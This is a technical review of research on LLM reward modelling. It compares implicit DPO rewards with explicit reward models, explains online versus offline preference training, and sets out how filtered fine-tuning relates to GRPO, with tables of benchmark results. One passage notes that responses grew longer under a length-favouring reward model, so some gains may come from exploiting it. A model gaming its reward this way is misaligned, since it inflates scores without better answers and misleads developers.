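The explicit model won all 18 comparisons on the original pairs and all 18 on the paraphrases, but rewording the responses barely widened its lead, from 10.6 points to 10.8. In French, where the responses share very few tokens with the training data, the lead was only 2.9 points. Razin and colleagues attribute the lead on the original pairs to tokens as well, because held-out responses already differ in wording from the training responses. That's plausible, and the explicit model may have lost accuracy in translation because small models represent the same meaning less consistently across languages. Still, the table is much better evidence that explicit rewards are more accurate on chat data than it is that tokens are the reason.

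Training on mathematics produced a larger gap between the two kinds of model. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both were about 97% accurate on held-out pairs from the same source, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Razin and colleagues treat the move from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change of wording within one subject, although the two datasets were built separately and may differ in other ways too.

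When the test subject differed from the training subject, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better. After training on UltraFeedback, they scored 22 points higher on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and about 8 points higher on code. After training on RewardMATH, they again did better on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%, while both kinds were close to chance on general chat. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage. It doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' results, because their datasets mostly covered chat, instruction following and summarisation rather than mathematics or code.

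Razin and colleagues tested two other explanations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An implicit reward uses the hidden states throughout a response, whereas an explicit reward uses only the last one, so they trained explicit reward models that used the average of all the hidden states. They also trained implicit reward models without the reference policy. Neither change altered the pattern. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause, since both kinds of model fitted the training pairs.

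They also trained a third kind of reward model, whose reward is the network's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. After UltraFeedback training, it scored 71.4% on the original pairs, 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones, and 61.6% on mathematics and code. This pattern is close to the explicit model's, even though the network has no added output layer. The difference between the implicit and explicit models therefore seems to come from the implicit model basing its reward on the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

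### Rewards for individual steps

The log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so an implicit reward can score part of a response. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used this to build a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Its training data had final answers labelled only as right or wrong. Explicit process reward models usually need labels for the steps, which are expensive.

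Implicit rewards are computed from token probabilities, so even simple formatting choices can affect them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compares several process reward models and marks the end of each step with a blank line for all the trained models except the implicit one, whose reward would have changed if the blank lines had been added.

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify a further problem, which is that training constrains only the total score for the whole response. If a wrong two-step solution should total −2, then step scores of −2 and 0, 0 and −2, or +3 and −5 all fit equally well, though they don't all place the error at the same step. To fix this, they train the average log-ratio after every token to predict whether the final answer will be right. They tested the method on ProcessBench, where a model must find the step at which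 a solution goes wrong. The scores below are F1 scores, and higher is better.

| Base model | DPO reward | Earlier implicit process reward | Gao and colleagues' repair | Explicit baseline (Q-RM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The repaired reward did at least as well as the explicit baseline with every base model on solutions formatted differently from the training data. On Qwen3-8B, the four methods scored between 46.7% and 47.3% when choosing the best of several complete answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the log-ratio is usable as a reward and that the loss caused the problem. Razin and colleagues kept the standard preference loss throughout, so their results are compatible with this conclusion.

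The repair also helped reinforcement learning. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 14.5% on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO with a final-answer check as the only reward. Adding step scores from the DPO reward lowered the average to 14.0%, while adding the repaired scores instead raised it to 16.3%.

Other papers have moved away from token-level implicit rewards. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole turns of a conversation, arguing that token-level scores are noisy and generalise poorly. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) extracts token rewards from an explicit process reward model and reports better results than with two implicit methods. It argues that a log-ratio measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, not whether a step is correct. However, the explicit model had been trained to judge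 individual steps, so the better results may be due to its having more information.

The strongest recent evidence for implicit rewards comes from agents, models that use tools to act over many steps. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' actions using the log-ratio between pairs of released models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. These scores beat dedicated reward models at choosing the best of eight attempts and at predicting which attempts would fail.

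They also had to correct the interpretation of the log-ratios. When a model only writes text, each token leads to one fixed next state, and the log-ratios add up to the total reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt. This no longer holds when the model uses tools or talks with users, because tool results and users' replies vary by chance. Oh and colleagues prove that, for an optimal policy, β times the log-ratio always equals an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action at that point. The sum of these advantages over an attempt leaves out the part of the result that was due to luck.

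The comparison does not hold training data equal, because the log-ratio draws on everything the released model learned from reinforcement learning, while the dedicated reward models had their own training sets. Oh and colleagues also picked the best way of combining token scores for each task separately, which probably inflates their method's results somewhat.

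## Offline and online training on the same preferences

Online RLHF usually produces better models than offline training on the same preference pairs, even though it needs no further human judgements once the developer has a reward model. If the reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO would use, the data-processing inequality implies that its scores contain no new information about human preferences. In principle, the developer wouldn't need fresh samples from the policy either, because the reward model, the reference policy and β already determine the best policy.

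### Early tests

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found little support for several natural explanations of the gap. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training. They relabelled four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons between chatbots, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training used a 770-million-parameter preference model, fitted to those same pairs, to label new samples from the policy.

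Online training generally did better than offline training at a given KL divergence and reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, though its lead was smaller for harmlessness and chatbot comparisons.

To test whether online training does better simply because its data cover more responses, Tang's team saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on them in random order. Keeping the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled pairs worked little better than ordinary offline data, except on the chatbot comparisons, where the results came close to those of online training. The team also tried offline training on better responses, taken from a finished online policy, but the new policy improved only slightly on the SFT model.

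Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly and online policies under 50%, so ranking accuracy couldn't explain the gap. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. When plain SFT on the preferred response replaced IPO, a gap remained on two datasets, but training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore mattered much less for SFT than for IPO.

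Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is important in itself, but that conclusion doesn't explain why the samples should help when their labels add no information.

### A comparison with the same pairs and optimiser

Swamy and colleagues tried to remove every difference except the training data. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model from each SFT model, each with one pass over the same set of about 92,900 human preference pairs.

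For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. DPO training then used these pairs with the same settings as before. This is "online" only in a loose sense, because the policy generated all its summaries before the training round began.

They made two main comparisons, each with three random seeds and with GPT-4o as the judge:

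- Starting from the SFT model, a round of online DPO beat offline DPO with the same number of training steps. The lead was about 10 to 12 points of win rate, and it stayed roughly constant when they used smaller fractions of the human data.
- Starting from the finished DPO policy, a round of online DPO beat a second pass of offline DPO. The reward model had seen only the pairs that DPO had already used, but it could still improve the policy.

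They also scored the policies on the training objective, which combines the fit to the human preference pairs with a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples. The additional online round improved this score too, so a bias in GPT-4o's judgments can't fully explain the gain.

### Five explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered six hypotheses, five of which they found wanting.

Tang and colleagues reached a conclusion close to the view that samples from the current policy have intrinsic value. Swamy's team object that the reward model can only estimate the labels people would give. Someone with the reward model could also compute the best policy without drawing any samples, by working backwards from every possible finished response. But this calculation is impossible for real language models, so sampling may still be the only practical way to find out which plausible responses the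 reward model scores highly, even if it adds no information.

**Offline training doesn't keep the policy close to the reference policy.** Song and colleagues' results on coverage suggest that this contributes to the performance gap between offline and online training. But adding a KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. Online training also does better on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy isn't particularly useful.

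They add that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. That point is weaker than it looks, because DPO restrains the policy only on the responses in its dataset. In the online runs those responses came from the reference policy itself, so the regulariser probably restrained the policy more effectively than in the offline runs.

**One possible explanation is that online training is an easier optimisation problem.** Offline and online training both used DPO, so a difference between optimisers can't explain the gap. Redundant samples might still make a good policy easier to find, as in the earlier comparison with Sudoku. To test this, Swamy's team also generated and labelled summaries for the posts in the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training set. The win rate barely changed. This is decent evidence against a general benefit from more samples, but newer samples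 for the same posts might still have helped.

**Reward models make better use of varied data.** The human preference pairs contained summaries from many policies. For some tasks, a reward model can learn more from such a mixture than a policy can. In a maze, a reward model only has to learn that routes reaching the exit without crossing a wall are better than others, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

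Swamy and colleagues tested this by replacing the human pairs with pairs written entirely by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the finished DPO policy, which they take as evidence against the hypothesis. However, online DPO from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO. They find this unsurprising, since both methods trained on the SFT model's summaries and differed mainly in who labelled them.

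The original lead of 10 to 12 points disappeared when the model in training generated the offline responses. Much of the lead was therefore probably due to which model wrote the responses the policy learned from. The gain over the finished DPO policy is harder to interpret because this experiment had no second offline pass for comparison.

**Explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** Swamy's team compared an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward and a version of that reward without the reference policy. The explicit model did best on held-out human pairs, and DPO's reward did worst. The order was the same when each model had to pick the best of many new summaries. The explicit model therefore generalised better, but it was also better on familiar data, which needs a separate explanation.

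### The simple-verifier hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues favour a hypothesis based on the generation-verification gap. If judging a summary is easier than writing one, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy under that rule. The policy may be complicated, but the procedure considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

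Suppose people prefer summaries that mention a post's main event. Many policies could rank the training pairs correctly, including some that rely on accidental details such as the opening word. A reward model that learns the simple rule about the main event excludes those policies before reinforcement learning begins.

Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward can be easier to learn than its best policy, even if the two searches are equally large because every reward has a best policy and every policy has an implicit reward. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones, and a reward can be simple when its best policy isn't. Shi and colleagues' argument about unfinished responses gives an example.

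Under this hypothesis, online training therefore has an advantage because it needs less data, not because it has access to more information. The advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons. The constant lead on smaller datasets neither confirms nor refutes this, because even the full dataset may be far too small to determine the best policy directly.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether summaries are easier to judge than to write. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better. This is consistent with a simple model being enough to judge summaries, although a shortage of labels could also explain why larger reward models did no better.

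They then looked for tasks on which online training should lose its advantage. In one, the model summarised each post in two words, with a limit of five tokens instead of the usual 53. With so few tokens to plan, writing a good summary should be about as easy as judging one. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. A round of online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

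In the other task, they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. A reward model could compute this score exactly only if it had learned the human summary for every post, and a policy that had learned those summaries could reproduce them. Online DPO did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the first policy still had room to improve.

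Both results match the hypothesis, but other explanations also predict them. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so the stored pairs cover more of what the policy might generate. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to improve the policy. The experiment with the SFT model's own summaries is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the first round of online training gave no advantage even though writing a summary was still harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

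### Ranking answers without writing them

They also use the hypothesis to explain why implicit rewards rank held-out pairs less accurately, arguing that learning an implicit reward is as hard as learning to generate. Razin and colleagues' work on Hamiltonian cycles undermines this claim, because their implicit reward model ranked new answers almost perfectly without writing a correct one.

The weaker rankings of implicit rewards must therefore have some other cause, such as the dependence on particular tokens that Razin and colleagues propose. But their result doesn't address the claim about how well the trained policies write. Their model is in fact a good example of a policy that fits its comparisons but can't generate correct cycles. Online training wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the reward model can't reward correct cycles if the policy never writes any.

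If Razin and colleagues are right about tokens, online training may do better simply because explicit reward models are more accurate on new responses, and the difficulty of generation would have little to do with it. The results on two-word summaries are some evidence against this explanation. Razin and colleagues' theory covers even one-token responses, so explicit rewards should keep their advantage on very short summaries, and online training should have kept at least some of its lead. Measuring the accuracy of both kinds of reward on that task would test the explanation more directly.

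### Coverage that improves with each batch

Swamy and colleagues sampled from their policies only once per round. When sampling continues, each update can also improve the data for the next one, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026). As the policy approaches the best one, its samples differ from each other in more of the ways that matter, so comparing them reveals more about the remaining errors. This analysis lets coverage change during training, while Song and colleagues treat it as fixed.

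Kim's team analyse DPO in repeated rounds. In each round the current policy writes n pairs of responses, a labeller compares them, and DPO fits a new policy to the new pairs while keeping the original reference policy. The policies are log-linear, and the class contains the best policy. If r is the distance between the current policy's parameters and the best ones, then with high probability, and up to a logarithmic factor,

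(next distance)² ≤ constant × C(r) / n

C(r) measures the worst coverage among policies within distance r of the best one. It is large when samples from at least one of these policies rarely show differences that would be common among the best policy's responses. Offline training samples every response pair from the starting policy, so its coverage never improves.

Suppose C(r) is e^r, the constant divided by n is 0.01, and the bound is exact. Online training moves a policy from a distance of 6 to 2.0, 0.27, 0.115 and then 0.106 over four rounds. With the same total number of comparisons, offline training only reaches 1.0, and it would need about 360 batches to reach 0.106.

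Suppose the starting distance is at most R and the aim is to get within ε of the best policy. Offline training needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Online training needs roughly the larger of C(R) and R²/ε², multiplied by log(R/ε). Both need enough data at the start to learn anything, but only offline training needs increasingly more data to make up for poor initial coverage as ε shrinks.

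This is a convincing reason to collect new preferences as a policy improves. It doesn't solve the original puzzle, because the analysis assumes that every new pair gets a fresh, accurate label. If a fixed reward model labels the pairs, the policy converges on that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also consider training on the differences between a reward model's scores, which is closer to the puzzle. They point out that exact scores contain no labelling noise, so in the log-linear case a single regression with enough samples recovers the best policy, and repeated rounds have no advantage. For more general policies, however, they use a different measure of coverage to prove that on-policy training converges faster.

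Carefully chosen offline data can also replace some of the online sampling. In one version of the method, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen beforehand to vary the relevant features as widely as possible. This version needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons it needs no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage.

### When the student cannot copy the expert

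Related work on imitation suggests that online sampling helps only under certain conditions. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a student model to learn from an expert model. In the offline method, the student is trained with SFT on the expert's responses. In the online method, called on-policy distillation, the student generates its own responses and learns to favour those to which the expert assigns high probability.

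To ensure that the student could represent the expert, they first trained each expert with GRPO from the student's own base model. They did this for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and for two sets of mathematics problems, using models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. SFT matched the expert on all three, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train.

SFT fell well short when the student learned from sources outside its own model family (ground-truth solutions for Countdown and a much larger DeepSeek model for grade-school mathematics). Zhang's team attribute this to misspecification. That's plausible, but an expert trained from the student's base model also writes like the student, so its responses may be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to what the student can represent.

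Their theory shows how misspecification can hurt offline imitation even when the student can answer perfectly. Suppose the expert nearly always solves a problem with an elegant argument that the student can't reproduce, and only once in 1,000 attempts uses a longer method that the student could learn. The demonstrations then rarely include the method the student needs. In online training, the student can try the longer method itself and see what probability the expert assigns to it.

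This works only if the expert's probabilities are a good guide to quality among the responses the student can write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an expert whose answers are points on a plane, spread around (−2, 2). An answer is correct if its second coordinate is at least zero. If a student's answers must be centred on a first coordinate of zero, it can still copy the expert's second coordinate, and 97.7% of its answers are correct. If the two coordinates of the centre must be equal, the student ends up centred on (0, 0), and only half its answers are correct.

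The choice of expert also mattered for real models. On-policy distillation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on the AIME mathematics competition from 25.0% to 32.8% with one 7-billion-parameter expert, but only to 27.1% with another. Neither this experiment nor the earlier ones directly compare online and offline imitation of the same out-of-reach expert, so the evidence that misspecification causes the online advantage is mostly theoretical.

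The experts in this work also provide new information about each sample, which a reward model fitted to old pairs can't do. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a model's own samples are always valuable. They are consistent with Shi and colleagues' prediction that the methods perform equally well when the models have enough capacity.

### How often the policy needs new samples

Fully online training is slow because the training and sampling machines have to wait for each other. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a compromise called semi-online DPO. A separate copy of the model writes the responses and receives the latest weights once every s training steps. Setting s to 1 gives online DPO, and never updating the copy gives offline DPO.

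They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and DPO learned from pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. For general instructions, an existing reward model ranked the responses, and DPO learned from the best and worst. The scores in the table are percentages. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2 responses, with a correction for length, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard responses.

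| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not tested | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
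| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating the sampling model every 100 steps (s = 100) worked as well as updating it at every step, and GRPO did no better than DPO. The differences among these methods were about the size of the standard errors. On general instructions, training with s = 100 was too unstable to use, and s = 10 was well behind online DPO on Arena-Hard, though not on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO was ahead of online DPO on one of these benchmarks and behind on the other.

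The loss seems to matter much less than the source of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses. Neither made a substantial difference in mathematics.

Their "offline DPO" is close to what Swamy and colleagues call online DPO, since in both the starting model writes one batch of responses and an automatic scorer ranks them. Swamy's team measured the benefit of replacing human pairs with such a batch, while the table shows the further benefit of refreshing the batch as the policy changes. A simpler verifier can't by itself explain that further benefit, because every method used the same scorer on a given task. Kim and colleagues' account fits better, at least for mathematics, where the checker labels each new answer accurately. The timing doesn't need to be exact, which is consistent with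 Tang and colleagues' finding that mildly shuffling their online data did no harm.

The reward model favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin's team corrected for length when choosing which version of each model to test, and both benchmarks try to control for it, but some of the gain in the scores for general instructions could still come from exploiting the reward model.

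### Getting similar results from offline data

A change to the loss can recover much of the online advantage without any new samples. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, made two modifications to DPO, GRPO and a related method called KTO:

- Every k steps, they replace the reference policy with the previous version of the policy in training.
- Before computing the loss, they clip each token's probability ratio between the two policies to a fixed range, from 0.22 to 4.48 in most experiments.

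The researchers trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on preference data labelled by a reward model. The offline responses came from other models, and the online responses came from the policy itself. Both settings used the same prompts and reward model. With the standard losses, online training had 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training on AlpacaEval 2. With the modified losses, offline training did about as well as standard online training. For GRPO, offline training was also more than six times as fast.

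Updating the reference policy accounted for most of the improvement, and clipping closed the rest of the gap. Replacing the reference policy brings each pair's implicit reward gap back near zero, which restores the weight the pair had lost under standard DPO. Updating the reference also weakens the constraint on the policy. Kim and colleagues show that fully optimising against the same reward K times, each time with the previous policy as the reference, is equivalent to dividing β by K.

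Swamy and colleagues' second online round may have benefited in the same way. It used the finished DPO policy as its reference, while their offline runs used the SFT model, so the runs differed in reference policy as well as training data. A new reference can't be enough on its own, though, because the rounds on two-word summaries and ROUGE-L also had one and gained little or nothing.

Liu and colleagues base a different explanation on prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics of how people misjudge probabilities. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They argue that training should sample responses according to the probabilities people perceive, that online samples match these probabilities more closely than offline ones, and that clipping of the kind used in PPO and GRPO reproduces part of people's misjudgement. They assume that biases measured with monetary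 gambles carry over to text, which they acknowledge may be wrong. Their experiments show that the two modifications work, but are much weaker evidence that human perception is the reason.

Results in mathematics were similar. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO but sampled new answers only once every 64 steps, generating 64 times as many each time. Standard GRPO did significantly worse under this schedule. The modified version reached 59.3% on MATH500, the same as fully online GRPO. Training collapsed when they replaced the reference policy at every step, so they had to replace it every 12 to 24 steps.

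The modifications work only with some offline data. Results were significantly worse when Liu's team trained on the quarter of the data to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability. Offline responses seem able to replace online samples only if the model could plausibly have generated them.

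## Fine-tuning on filtered samples and reinforcement learning

When a program can mark answers right or wrong, a developer doesn't need preference pairs. The developer can use the marks as rewards for reinforcement learning, or use RFT, which does SFT on the responses that pass. When the samples come from the current policy, RFT has the same average gradient as the simplest form of reinforcement learning.

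### One gradient from fresh samples

Let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The policy's pass rate on a prompt, p, is the total probability of its passing responses, and plain reinforcement learning tries to raise it. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇p = sum over passing responses of π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x)

This gradient is an average over the policy's own samples. Each passing response contributes ∇ log π(y | x), the direction SFT would follow for that response, and each failing response contributes nothing. So a developer who samples from the current policy, deletes the failures and takes one SFT step on the rest has taken a policy-gradient step, up to a constant factor.

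The usual baseline gives failed samples a negative advantage without changing the average gradient. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, the policy gives the right one 10% of the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the right answer. The gradient of log π is 0.9 for the right answer and −0.1 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, the average update is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With a baseline of 0.1, right answers contribute 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 and wrong answers contribute 0.9 × (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.009, for the same total of 0.09.

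For a single step on fresh samples, fine-tuning on filtered samples and reinforcement learning make the same update on average, so learning from mistakes can't explain why reinforcement learning would work better, as is often claimed. Failed samples can still change how noisy the steps are, and the updates match only until the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples.

### What SFT maximises on old samples

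Standard RFT samples once and then trains for several passes over the result. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this maximises. The pass rate of the trained policy can be written as an average over the reference policy's samples, with each sample weighted by π / π_ref. Since any positive number u satisfies u ≥ 1 + log u,

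p ≥ average over reference samples of [reward × (1 + log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))]

Only log π(y | x) depends on the trained policy, so maximising the right-hand side is the same as SFT on the passing samples. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, and the two sides have the same value and gradient. The first step of RFT is therefore a true policy-gradient step. The bound then loosens as the policy moves away from the reference.

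Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers. The left lever gives a reward half the time, the right lever always gives one, and the reference policy pulls each equally often. After filtering, the data contain two right pulls for every left pull, and SFT copies that ratio. The table gives the true average reward and the lower bound for several policies.

| Probability of pulling right | Average reward | Lower bound |
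|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference policy) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 67% (after SFT) | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 100% (best policy) | 1.000 | minus infinity |

SFT stops at 67% because the bound falls beyond that point, even though the true reward keeps rising. Qin and Springenberg say the problem is that SFT can't use the information in failed samples. But fresh samples would also solve the problem, without training on failures. If the developer resamples from the new policy and filters again, the odds of pulling right double each round, so the probability rises from 67% to 80%, then 89%, then 94%.

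The example also depends on a lever that gives a reward at random. A mathematics checker always gives a particular response the same mark, so a policy that copied the passing samples perfectly would always pass, no matter how loose the bound is. The levers are a better model of a choice between two approaches. If one approach works on every problem and another works on half of them, and the policy can't tell which half, RFT will keep using the worse approach a third of the time.

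To fix this, Qin and Springenberg propose importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which multiplies each sample's loss by the ratio between a recent copy of the policy and the reference policy. If the copy is fully up to date, this recovers the policy gradient, and in the lever example it reaches 100%. In practice, they clip or smooth the ratios for the same reason Nguyen and colleagues cap theirs.

Qin and Springenberg tested iw-SFT by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. It scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 64.1%, compared with 60.6% for plain SFT. The traces came from Google's Gemini, whose probabilities aren't available, so they used the starting Qwen model as the reference policy. The experiment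 supports the weighting as a heuristic more than it supports the bound. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which limits each SFT update in the way PPO does, found that iw-SFT behaved similarly to its own method during training but ended with worse results.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why it is risky to try to fix RFT by putting the failures back into the old data. Training can keep lowering the log-probability of a failed response without limit, which can ruin the model. Removing the failures gives the objective an upper bound, but it also keeps the policy close to the one that generated the samples, so the policy can make only limited progress before it needs new samples. Using failures safely is therefore hard to separate from using fresh samples.

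### Demonstrations and inverse-probability weights

In ordinary SFT, the target is a demonstration that someone else wrote. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite its gradient as an average over the policy's own samples:

SFT gradient = average over y from π of [(1 if y is the demonstration, otherwise 0) / π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

The gradient of supervised fine-tuning looks like a policy gradient with a reward for matching the demonstration exactly, multiplied by a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability that the policy would write the demonstration. If the policy would write it once in 1,000 attempts, the weight is 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that these weights produce excessively large gradients, unstable training and poor generalisation.

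The instability part of this argument isn't convincing. SFT takes the demonstration from the dataset instead of sampling it from the policy, and applies ∇ log π with a coefficient of 1, so the large weight and the small chance of a match always cancel. The formula does show a difference in objectives. SFT raises log π of the demonstration, whereas the matching reward would raise π itself. The gradient of π is close to zero for a response that the model would almost never write, and the inverse weight offsets this, which lets SFT teach a model something unfamiliar.

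Wu and colleagues remove the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, a method called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT.

That is a big improvement for a one-line change, but the derivation doesn't explain it well. The derivation calls for weighting by the probability of the *whole response*, and when Wu's team tried this, the score was 15.8%, slightly below the untrained model. They attribute this to whole-response probabilities being too small to train with. Token weights instead concentrate training on tokens that the model already favours. Wu's team also tested every model by sampling at temperature 1.0, where a model that is more sure of its tokens makes fewer random slips. Some of the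 gain may therefore come from a sharper distribution rather than better reasoning. Scores from always taking the most probable token would help to settle this.

DFT's weighting hurts accuracy when a model has to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same weakness in medicine. They show that DFT optimises a tighter lower bound than SFT when the demonstrations have unequal probabilities. However, its weighting is self-reinforcing, because demonstrations to which the model already assigns high probability get more and more of the weight. Their method, ASFT, adds a KL penalty for departing from the starting model. With 10,000 training examples, the average scores were as follows.

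| Training | Medicine (Llama-2-7B) | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 16.7 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 31.0 | 16.8 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 28.8 |

The KL penalty did not help plain SFT, so it seems to help specifically by limiting DFT's drift. With 100,000 medical examples, DFT overtook SFT, scoring 38.1 to SFT's 35.7, but ASFT still led with 40.0. In mathematics, with 30,000 examples, DFT did slightly better than ASFT.

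*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same analogy and reaches nearly the opposite rule. It treats SFT as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 and no baseline, and criticizes SFT for giving examples the model has already mastered as much weight as unsolved ones. It proposes weighting each example by 1 minus the model's current success probability, which gives the most weight to the examples that DFT mostly ignores. Both rules follow from comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which is better. DFT's results suggest that the better rule depends on whether the model already knows roughly how to do the task.

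### The argument that GRPO is filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, approach the equivalence from the other side, arguing that GRPO reduces to a form of SFT. Their argument rests on how GRPO describes text generation:

- The state is the text so far, and choosing a token fully determines the next state.
- Only the finished response earns a reward, and GRPO gives every token in it the same share of the credit.

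Under these assumptions, generating a response is a bandit problem in which each possible response is a single action. The policy gets no feedback between tokens, and the algorithm doesn't estimate how much each token contributed to the reward.

Samineni and colleagues then simplify the GRPO objective. They drop the KL penalty, assume that no token's probability has moved far enough for GRPO's clipping to apply, and assume a pass-or-fail reward. All passing responses to a prompt then have the same positive advantage, and all failing ones have the same negative advantage. Maximizing the simplified objective raises the log-probability of passing responses and lowers that of failing ones, with weights that depend on the pass rate. They call this filtered iterative SFT. Their own version weights passes and failures equally and skips prompts whose responses all pass or all fail.

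The algebra is correct, but calling the method SFT stretches the term. Ordinary SFT never lowers the probability of a response, and it doesn't need new samples from the model at each step. Weights of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure give an average gradient of exactly 2∇p before any prompts are skipped, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This is the ordinary policy gradient with a different learning rate. The argument gives good reason to think that GRPO uses very few of reinforcement learning's methods, particularly those for assigning credit to individual steps, but not that a developer could replace GRPO with RFT.

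Their experiments compared GRPO with three versions of filtered training, all on fresh samples. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle.

| Training | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Passes and failures | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
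| Passes only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
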